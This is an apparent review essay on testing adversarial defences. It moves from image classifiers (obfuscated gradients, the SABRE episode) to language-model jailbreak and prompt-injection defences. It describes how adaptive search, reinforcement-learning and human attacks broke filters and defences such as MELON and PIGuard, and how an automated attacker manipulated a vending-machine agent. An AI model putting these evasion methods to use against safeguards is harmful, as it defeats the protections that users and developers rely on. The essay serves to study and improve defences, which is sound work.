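In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker gets another turn. They also warned against averaging results across attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. The classifier is 50% accurate against each attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture fools it every time.

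An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does, which no number of failed attacks can prove. The best evidence testers can get is that they tried hard to break the defence and failed. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask people who build a defence to do their best to break it once it is finished. They also hold attackers to the limits of what the defence is claimed to do. If a defence is claimed to resist only small changes to a picture, a large change that fools it may be worth publishing, but it does not disprove the claim.

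### How image defences failed

By 2017, many attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had failed, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting altered pictures, which sounded easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors in the first seven papers on the idea. One of these methods retrains a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about the eleventh class. An attacker who knows about it can search for an altered picture that the classifier labels as the wrong digit. This search succeeded every time, and it needed changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

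An attacker who knows how a defence works can still fail to break it if the attack is badly designed. Another detector runs each picture through the network many times, with different parts switched off at random each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it the way they had attacked the others, it caught 60% of their pictures. They found that the quantity they were optimising suited their search method badly. They replaced it with one that targeted many randomised copies of the network at once, and the attack then worked 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good detector. Carlini and Wagner still thought it the best of the ten, because on colour photographs it forced an attacker to make changes five times as large, though people could not see those either.

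Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop them even if every harmful input still fools the classifier. Biggio's group ran into flat gradients by accident in 2013. By 2018 people were building defences that produced them, sometimes without realising it.

Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it, so that 0.43 becomes 0.4. The attacker's program computes how the classifier's score would change if the pixel were very slightly brighter, say 0.431. That also rounds to 0.4, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero, as it is for almost every other pixel. After a hundred steps, the program returns the original picture unchanged. The classifier labels it correctly, and the tester counts this as a success for the defence. But raising the pixel to 0.46 would make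 it round to 0.5, and a suitable combination of such changes can still fool the classifier. The program fails to find that combination because the gradient is zero.

Athalye and colleagues called this effect *obfuscated gradients* and showed how to get round it. The attacker runs each picture through the whole defence to see the score, but pretends that the rounding is absent when working out which way to step. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, the attacker uses

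$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{\,z = g(x)}.$$

This works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so a direction that increases the classifier's error at the rounded picture also tends to increase it at the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. A defence can also spoil gradients by adding randomness, and the attacker then averages the gradient over many random draws. Another kind of defence passes the picture through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker can often replace that computation with a simple approximation, as with rounding.

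Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks beat six of these completely and one in part. One defence, which combined adversarial training with re-encoding the pixels in discrete steps, was less robust than adversarial training alone. The classifier had reportedly labelled 80% of attacked pictures correctly, but it labelled only 30% correctly under the new attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. It had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

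The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and their claims were much more modest. Athalye's group also listed signs of a hidden gradient, which anyone can check for. One is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. Another is that an attacker who may change the picture without limit sometimes fails.

These criticisms changed how people tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported that the share of new defences that had faced an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's group then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took from top conferences. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without working out what would beat theirs. Tramèr's group needed no new techniques, only careful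 reading of each defence, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Their result is weak evidence of how often defences fail in general, because they picked the thirteen to illustrate a range of ideas. The ICLR study is better evidence, since it took every defence that met its criteria.

Carlini worked on all three studies. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he agrees that papers he co-wrote have probably broken more image defences than everyone else's combined. A break is easy to check because the attacker can share the altered pictures for anyone to run, which eases the suspicion raised by a record that depends so much on one person. The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences in Tramèr's study acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

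### One minus sign

The advice to test against adaptive attackers had been in print for years by 2024, when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called SABRE. SABRE cleans up pictures before they reach the classifier, and the paper claimed it was about three times as robust as the best earlier work. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the results were impossible. One was an accuracy of about 93% against an attacker who could shift every pixel by up to half of the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so the classifier could do no better than chance.

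Carlini changed one line of the code and accuracy under attack dropped to 0%. The inventors released a revised version, and this happened three more times. In the third version, a rounding step made the gradient exactly zero, as in the example above, and the defence appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for an attack, switched it back on for the test, and got 0% again. In the fourth version, following the gradient made the classifier more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

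SABRE's inventors replied that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each picture, and that attacks designed specifically against SABRE were outside the scope of their paper. By 2024, then, some researchers were using the term without testing their defenses against attacks designed to break them.

Carlini used what looks like the same defence as a warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. He did not name the defence, but it came from that conference. When he ran its code, the classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and 100% accurate on a sample under its inventors' own attack. After he changed one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%.

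He then showed the best results on the standard test. In 2020, progress looked roughly linear, and extending the line would have given about 90% accuracy under attack within a few years, but progress levelled off. He said that more than nine thousand papers had produced very limited progress on one small problem, and that alignment researchers had chosen a harder one. An image defence at least has a clear definition of failure, and he could tell within two days whether one worked. He did not think anyone could do that for a language model.

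Robust accuracy has hardly improved since. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record by three points to 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 98 models on the public leaderboard for this test. The most robust kept 75.28% accuracy, and none was newer than 2024. Researchers may have stopped making progress or just stopped submitting models. The leaderboard uses a fixed set of four attacks, so an adaptive attacker could only lower these scores.

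Still, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the best defence in their 2018 study, so adversarial training has improved a good deal. The highest achievable accuracy may also be below 100%. Bartoldson's group predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy to about 90% at most. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90% on such pictures, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

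The gains come with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The leaderboard's best model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best undefended classifier gets 99.5%, so the defended model makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Adversarial training also gives little protection against kinds of change that the training left out, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). And 70% accuracy under attack does little to stop an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 76% of the time.

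### The same pattern with language models

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, warned that work on chatbots was about to repeat this history. Their example was a defence published about a month after Zou's suffix attack. It cuts each message into every possible piece, uses a second model to check whether any piece is a harmful request, and refuses the message if one is. The original request is always one of the pieces, so no suffix can hide it, and this gave the defence a provable guarantee. In much less than a day, Schwinn's group got around it by rewording the request to sound harmless and searching for a suffix that would make the answer open with harmful text. The second model did not flag either part.

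They called this a demonstration, not a full evaluation, and they did not have the defence's code. It also doesn't count as a break under the 2019 guide's rule, because the defence's guarantee covered only attackers who start from a recognisably harmful request. But it did show that this threat model was too narrow, since no real attacker has to start that way.

Two years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested language model defences the way the earlier studies had tested image defences. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

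They used four families of attack, which all repeat the same cycle of proposing some text, scoring the result, keeping what works and trying again:

- Gradient attacks are a version of Zou's suffix search. The team thought them unreliable on language models and used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning attacks, one language model writes attacks on another and sees the replies and a score. It gets five tries per session, and the team uses the scores to train it to do better.
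- Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts. A language model rewrites some of them, a second one grades the results from 1 to 10, and the best go back into the pool.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, who saw how the model responded to each attempt.

The team chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work on each defence and checked the successes by hand. The hand checks mattered because the automated attacks could also raise their scores in ways that showed nothing about the defence. One did so by repeating a phrase many times.

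The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads material that may contain injected instructions. The table shows the share of 80 test cases in which the injection worked, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with the search attack. Both models are from 2025.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
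|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded three times out of four. Anyone who had tested a useless defence on that model with only the fixed attack could have reported that the defence stopped every attempt.

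Two prompting defences are Spotlighting, which adds text telling the model which material to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task, so reminding the model of the task did not help. A third prompting defence, RPO, adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

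Three defences train the model on known attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injection, failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for attackers on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Image researchers had already found that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. The adversarial training that withstood testing in 2018 searches for a new attack at every training step.

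*Filters* are separate models that screen another model's inputs or outputs. The filters Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard failed for much the same reason as the detectors of 2017, which is that an attacker can fool the added model too. PIGuard resisted best, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

The last group *relies on a secret*, so Kerckhoffs's principle applies directly. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON blocks it, because the action must have come from the material the agent read. The attacker is not supposed to know about the dummy request. On an open model from Meta, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time with the paper.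 The injections it produced with the paper told the agent to do nothing unusual if it was only summarising. The dummy request was a poor secret by the 2019 standard, because an attacker could get past it without learning its exact words. Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the material, failed in every case.

The team could compare the human competitors with the automated search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The competitors together beat all 29, while the search beat 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since it sets the combined results of hundreds of people against a single run of the search. The best individual to attempt all 29 managed 75%.

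### Why people who knew the rule did not follow it

Part of the answer is that adaptive attacks are harder to run on language models than on image models, where an attack is a short program that runs quickly. Zou's suffix search takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find one 20-token suffix, and even then it often fails against a defence. Hiring skilled human attackers is also expensive. Nasr's group think these difficulties pushed researchers towards two shortcuts: running somebody else's attack program unchanged, or reusing a fixed list of old jailbreaks. They called the result strictly worse than the state of image research a decade earlier.

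Schwinn's group had recommended simple shared benchmarks so that people could compare results. They meant a shared list of *goals*, such as requests that a model should refuse, with the attacker free to pursue each goal in any way. A shared list of *attacks* also makes results comparable, but it is a much weaker test, because developers can read it before building their defence and may even train on it.

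The effort required for an adaptive attack can't be the whole explanation, because SABRE was an image defence and the right attack on it took almost none. In the podcast interview, Carlini says that a defence from that conference took him an hour or two to break. He blames reviewers, in part, for preferring a paper that claims near-perfect robustness to one that claims a small improvement. To show how visible SABRE's problems were, he gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and pictures of the paper, and it pointed out two of the impossible results. Authors also have little incentive to attack their own defence seriously, because it is hard to publish once they have broken it, and the people with the most practice at breaking defences usually work somewhere else.

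Nasr's group ask people who design a defence to spend some time attacking it by hand, and to release it in a form that others can easily try. Both steps take little effort, but they don't change what reviewers reward.

### What the broken defences say about real products

A company that sells a chatbot could accept the numbers in the table but object that they barely apply to its product. Commercial systems combine refusal training with filters and account monitoring, so an attacker has to get past all of them. Nasr's group mostly tested one defence at a time. They often gave the attacker more feedback than a customer would get, including the filter's confidence scores. They also set no firm limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break.

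Some of their own results support the objection. MetaSecAlign let through 96% of injections alone and 64% with PIGuard added. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. The competition result is less reliable, though, since submissions against most models succeeded more often with PromptGuard in place than with no defence, presumably because different people were trying with different amounts of effort.

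The count of twelve out of twelve excludes designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that injected text can't add new actions. The team left these designs out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their test cases. They are probably the strongest candidates against prompt injection, though they suit only tasks where the plan doesn't depend on what the agent reads.

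However, the search attack needed far less than unlimited effort. It had a cap of 800 queries per case and rarely used them all. Successful attacks on Gemini with PIGuard took a median of 46 queries, and the highest median for any such combination was 110. Nasr's group also report that attacks still got through when they combined several filters, although they consider filters useful against careless attackers.

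The objection is therefore a good reason not to judge a product's safety by the failure of one component. But it doesn't justify going back to testing against fixed lists, because a layered product's defences are also chosen before the attacker moves. The fair test is an adaptive attack on the whole system by people who know every layer and face the same limits as real users, such as losing an account after too many suspicious requests. How much protection those limits give depends on the resources an attack requires.

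## Which assumptions about attacks broke down with language?

Testing against an adaptive attacker only works if people agree on what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly agreed. In their standard test, the attacker may change a picture slightly, succeeds if the classifier mislabels it, and follows a gradient to find the worst change. Anyone with the code can check the result. None of this holds for chatbots, and some researchers doubted the restriction to small changes long before jailbreaks.

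### Few real attackers need invisible changes

In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attacker would have to obey that limit. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, whose own work had helped to make small changes to pictures a standard subject. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may move it only a small $L_p$ distance. They then described five possible rules, from the strictest to the loosest, and looked for a real case of each:

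| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | They found no convincing example |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that seems ordinary to a person | An innocent-sounding voicemail gives orders to a voice assistant while its owner listens |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run |
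| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone pirating a broadcast of a match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because viewers will put up with this to see the match. Many attackers would prefer less noticeable changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found none who would have to give up if a change was visible.

The papers' usual example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer's group pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. $L_p$ distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by that measure, though hardly anyone would see it.

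Gilmer's group objected only to papers that presented this work as security. They accepted that scientists might have other reasons to study small changes, and they exempted research on spam and malware, which had started from real attackers. A decent defence of the rule is that resisting small changes is necessary for security, even if it isn't sufficient, because a classifier that fails against an attacker who may do very little will also fail against one who may do more. The rule also let researchers compare their results, since everyone's attacker had the same limit, but it lost that advantage too with language models.

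### A jailbreak has no original to stay close to

The limit on changes to a picture keeps the attack hidden. It also ensures that the original label is still correct, so researchers know which answers are wrong.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why this reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A developer wants certain answers never to appear, whatever the user types, so the attacker's prompt doesn't have to resemble an original. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) had already noted that people don't check what goes into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by making a change invisible. The only firm limit is the amount of text the model can read, which is usually far more than an attack needs. Jailbreaks therefore belong near the bottom of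 Gilmer's table, though some prompt injections belong higher up, for instance if the user might read the email that contains the instruction.

An attacker may even be able to change the model. Retraining would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can train it to be wrong. But someone who downloads an open chatbot to get dangerous information has a good reason to retrain it until it stops refusing. They don't mind if it gets worse at other things, as long as it keeps the knowledge they want. Researchers who try to build open models that resist retraining have to defend against someone who can alter both the input and the model.

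It is also harder to say what should *not* count as an attack. Rando's group give the example of a user who pastes in some harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing. Most people would exclude this case, but there is no general rule for deciding which others to exclude.

Testers also lost a useful check on their own tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if a defence survives, the test is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check doesn't carry over to chatbots, where automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the text. When an attack fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

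Rando's group also consider the view that jailbreaks are an easier problem than adversarial images. On this view, an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, so that the developer would not have forbidden any single answer. This reply is convincing for dangerous knowledge but less convincing for something like a racial slur, which stays recognisable however the user asks for it, and the difference matters for proposed remedies.

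### Scoring an answer

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on a chatbot and 80 of them get an answer instead of a refusal. An expert reads the 80 answers and finds usable harmful content in 20, while the rest are vague, wrong or off topic. The attack success rate is 80% if success means getting past the refusal, and 20% if it means getting what the attacker wanted. The higher figure measures how often refusal training failed, and the lower one is closer to the harm that could follow.

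Checking whether an attack worked is harder with language models than with image classifiers, where a program could compare the classifier's label with the correct one. Zou's group scored their adversarial suffixes largely by checking replies for set phrases. Most later researchers used a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether a reply was harmful.

Rando and colleagues describe several problems with using a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Such judges are less accurate than people, and many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Text that manipulates the chatbot may also manipulate the judge, making a strong attack look like a failure. The judge may also be too similar to the defence. If a developer filters the chatbot's answers with the same model that later judges them, the filter will remove everything the judge would have marked as harmful,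 and the defence will get a perfect score no matter how much harmful text the model misses.

Schwinn and colleagues cite research that found judges were often only slightly better than guessing. Human judgment isn't a simple solution either, because someone who knows nothing about explosives can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Researchers also use many different judges. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a collection of testing software from the Technical University of Munich, includes 13 from earlier work, which could in principle produce 13 different success rates for the same set of replies.

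StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used attempt to do better. It has 313 hand-picked harmful requests in six categories and its own method of grading the replies. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Souly's group also tried jailbreaks on models deliberately left without safety training. These models had not been trained to refuse, so the group could see what the jailbreaks did to the answers. Souly's group also applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions and found that models answered them less well. But a language model still graded the harmful answers.

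### How much a jailbreak damages the answer

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated jailbreaks without the judge. They taught models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer. A program can check the mathematics answers, and the researchers knew how well each model had done before they taught it to refuse.

One of the researchers' tests used a model's existing refusals. They rewrote arithmetic problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because the rewriting might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

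They defined the *jailbreak tax* as the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

Accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions the model did not refuse, to distinguish a weak jailbreak from a damaging one. In the earlier example, 20 of the 80 answers, or 25%, were usable. If the model would have given a usable answer half the time without safeguards, the tax is (50 − 25) / 50, or 50%.

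The eight types of jailbreak tested differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy, even among those that got past refusal almost equally often. One that fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy only a little. Others, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics. Since the best jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, refusal training had evidently left the models' abilities intact, and the losses came from the way the attacker asked.

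Jailbreaks don't seem to make stronger models' answers much worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's models, using multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers who had targeted real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and used the best, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

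The reason is partly the one Wei's group had found with Base64. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the request into some kind of code, and a weak model makes mistakes in decoding it. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The jailbreaks reduced performance about twice as much on questions that need a lot of reasoning as on questions of recall, with average losses of 21.8% and 12.0% on the two tests at the extremes. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much jailbreaks degrade the kind of help a serious attacker needs.

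The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to put in front of a request so that filters let the request through. It got 92% to 100% of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's filter and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. The text seems to work on the filter without much effect on how the model answers the question. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a strong model less useful to an attacker.

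As models improve, the rate of non-refusal comes closer to the rate of good answers, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack misleads less than it did in 2023. But a correct answer isn't necessarily harmful, because, as Nikolić's group note, the attacker might have found the same information with an internet search.

### Why gradient search stopped finding the worst case

Automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and reliably came close to the worst case, so a tester could treat a strong gradient attack as a fair measure of robustness. Text allows an enormous number of possible attacks, with no smooth path between them. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. The gradient only roughly predicts which token replacement will help, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random.

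The search objective is also a problem, because nobody has a formula for harm. The usual method instead maximises the chance of an agreeing phrase, in the hope that a harmful answer will follow. Many of the best human attacks use a role, an argument, or a conversation that approaches its subject over several turns, and a program that swaps one token at a time is unlikely to find any of these. Rando's group cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which human attackers still beat automated ones. Schwinn and colleagues add that other researchers got close to 100% success by starting the search from human-written text.

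This weakness can make a simple defence look good. Jain's group estimated in 2023 that Zou's suffix search needed between a hundred thousand and a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. They then adapted some of image researchers' simplest defences to text and tested them.

One of these looks for gibberish. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and a filter can average the negative logarithms over a message of $n$ tokens:

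$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

This average is the logarithm of the *perplexity*. It is 2.3 if each token in an ordinary sentence has a probability of about one in ten, and 9.2 if each token in a suffix has a probability of one in ten thousand. These figures are invented, but suffixes from the search do stand out this way. The stricter version of the filter checks ten tokens at a time, so that a short strange passage isn't averaged out by a long ordinary message.

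The table gives the results for Vicuna, the open chatbot that Zou's group had also attacked:

| Defence | Result of the suffix attack | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% succeed | None |
| Perplexity filter, ten tokens at a time | None get past the filter | Flags 15% of ordinary requests |
| Another model paraphrases the request | 5% succeed | Answers about 10% worse |
| Breaking tokens into smaller pieces | 52% succeed | A moderate loss of quality |

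Paraphrasing undid the attack entirely, leaving a 5% success rate, the same as without any suffix. With Alpaca, another open model, paraphrasing lowered the success rate only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

Jain and colleagues got a surprising result when they let the attacker adapt. Attackers had beaten the image detectors of 2017 by adding the detector to the attack's objective. But when the group added low perplexity to the objective of the suffix search, giving it much weight made the suffix stop working. The best compromise was a suffix half as long, which got past the strict filter 32% of the time and succeeded on 52% of requests when there was no filter. The paraphrasing defence was easier to beat, at least in principle. With full access to the paraphrasing model, the group found an input that the model turned into exactly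 the adversarial text they had chosen.

They concluded that simple defences should be reconsidered, and that researchers should limit text attackers by computing budget instead of by how much they change the input. They also argued, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, that testing against an attacker with full knowledge is too strict for many real products, since systems such as Apple's Face ID depend partly on secrecy. However, they warned that the weakness of text search might not last, and that an attacker could get round such defences by choosing a different search method.

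Human attackers and language models write attacks in ordinary sentences, which lack the unusual perplexity that a filter looks for. Nasr's group relied mainly on such attacks in 2025. Jain's filter is therefore good evidence about one search method but weak evidence about attackers in general.

### Trained attackers against human experts

The obvious replacement for gradient search is a language model that learns to attack through reinforcement learning, like the one Nasr's group used. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of one of its main models.

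GPT-Red mostly attacks agents through prompt injection. It can change one thing the agent will read, such as a search result or an email, and test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. The models it attacks are trained at the same time and rewarded for resisting, so it has to keep finding new methods.

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took the scenarios from a prompt injection contest held in late 2025, removed the contestants' attacks, and had models write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing, and better when it could test. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate by a wide margin. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents and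 cancel another customer's order.

Trained attackers have therefore overtaken the people in that contest at prompt injection in scenarios that are already set up. The researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would miss. Security also depends on the best attack rather than the typical one that an average describes, and the competitors in Nasr's study did best when their results were combined.

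The comparison also doesn't cover jailbreaks, where success is again hard to score. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, which gives the attacker a clear reward. For harmful answers, OpenAI instead used a written scale of how close the reply came to the most harmful one possible. It also had to add a rule against attacks that contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to reword it, similar to the repeated-text case Rando's group had described.

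Smaller experiments show that success in training may not carry over to new kinds of goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds.

Trained attackers also tend to produce increasingly similar attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much the attacks on each harmful request differed and found that after 12 rounds of training this variety had fallen to 61–63% of its original level, while the success rate kept rising. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), traced the decline mainly to rewarding only success. Attacks that resembled earlier successful ones worked more often, so training kept favouring them. Training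 the defender at the same time delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Perez's question-writing model had also become repetitive in 2022, when it settled on the word "invisible".

OpenAI saw this too when it trained early versions of GPT-Red against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, though the evidence that the final model's attacks are varied comes mostly from reading them. Variety matters because a tester wants to find every weakness in a defence, and an attacker with one reliable trick has little reason to look for others.

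When a lightweight trained attacker fails, it is even weaker evidence that a system is secure. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that a lightweight attacker, limited to five queries per case, never succeeded against agents using a web browser. The researchers sensibly declined to conclude that a stronger attacker would also fail.

People are still in demand for this work. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* featured Matt Fredrikson, who helped develop the 2023 suffix attack. His company, Gray Swan AI, runs an arena where more than 15,000 people have tried to break AI systems for prize money.

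A strong automated attacker also makes adversarial training practical for text. Generating new attacks during training was impractical for Jain's group, so they trained on existing human-written ones, and the suffix attack's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios, though this only tested the model against the attacker it had trained with. On types of attack and task held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, which is an improvement but still leaves considerable room for new attacks.

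### Tests that nobody can repeat

Because SABRE's code was public and its classifier stayed the same, Carlini could show that it failed. A researcher who attacks a commercial chatbot has neither advantage. Companies update their models without notice and often respond to a published attack by blocking that particular attack. Someone who repeats the test a few months later may be testing a different system under the same name.

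Soon after the suffix attack appeared, for example, some companies changed their models, and the suffixes stopped working. Schwinn's group point out that outsiders can't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had only added a filter. Rando and colleagues see the same difficulty in claims that each new model is harder to attack than the last. They think this may well be true of typical attacks, but they see little progress against the worst ones, and outsiders are least able to run worst-case tests.

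Using open models solves only part of the problem, because small differences in the code can change the result. For example, a suffix search chooses tokens, but a real user types text, which the system then splits into tokens. Where the suffix meets the rest of the message, two tokens may merge into one, so an attack that works in the laboratory may be impossible to type. Earlier software missed such cases because it checked only the suffix. The Munich researchers checked the whole message, and in 94% of 3,000 runs they found impossible suffixes that the older check had let through.

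This and similar corrections raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, though the model, requests and attack stayed the same. A difference of that size between two papers could easily be credited to a better defence. Even running several prompts at once can change a model's answers. When prompts were run together on one open model, standard software reproduced the model's single-prompt answer only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version.

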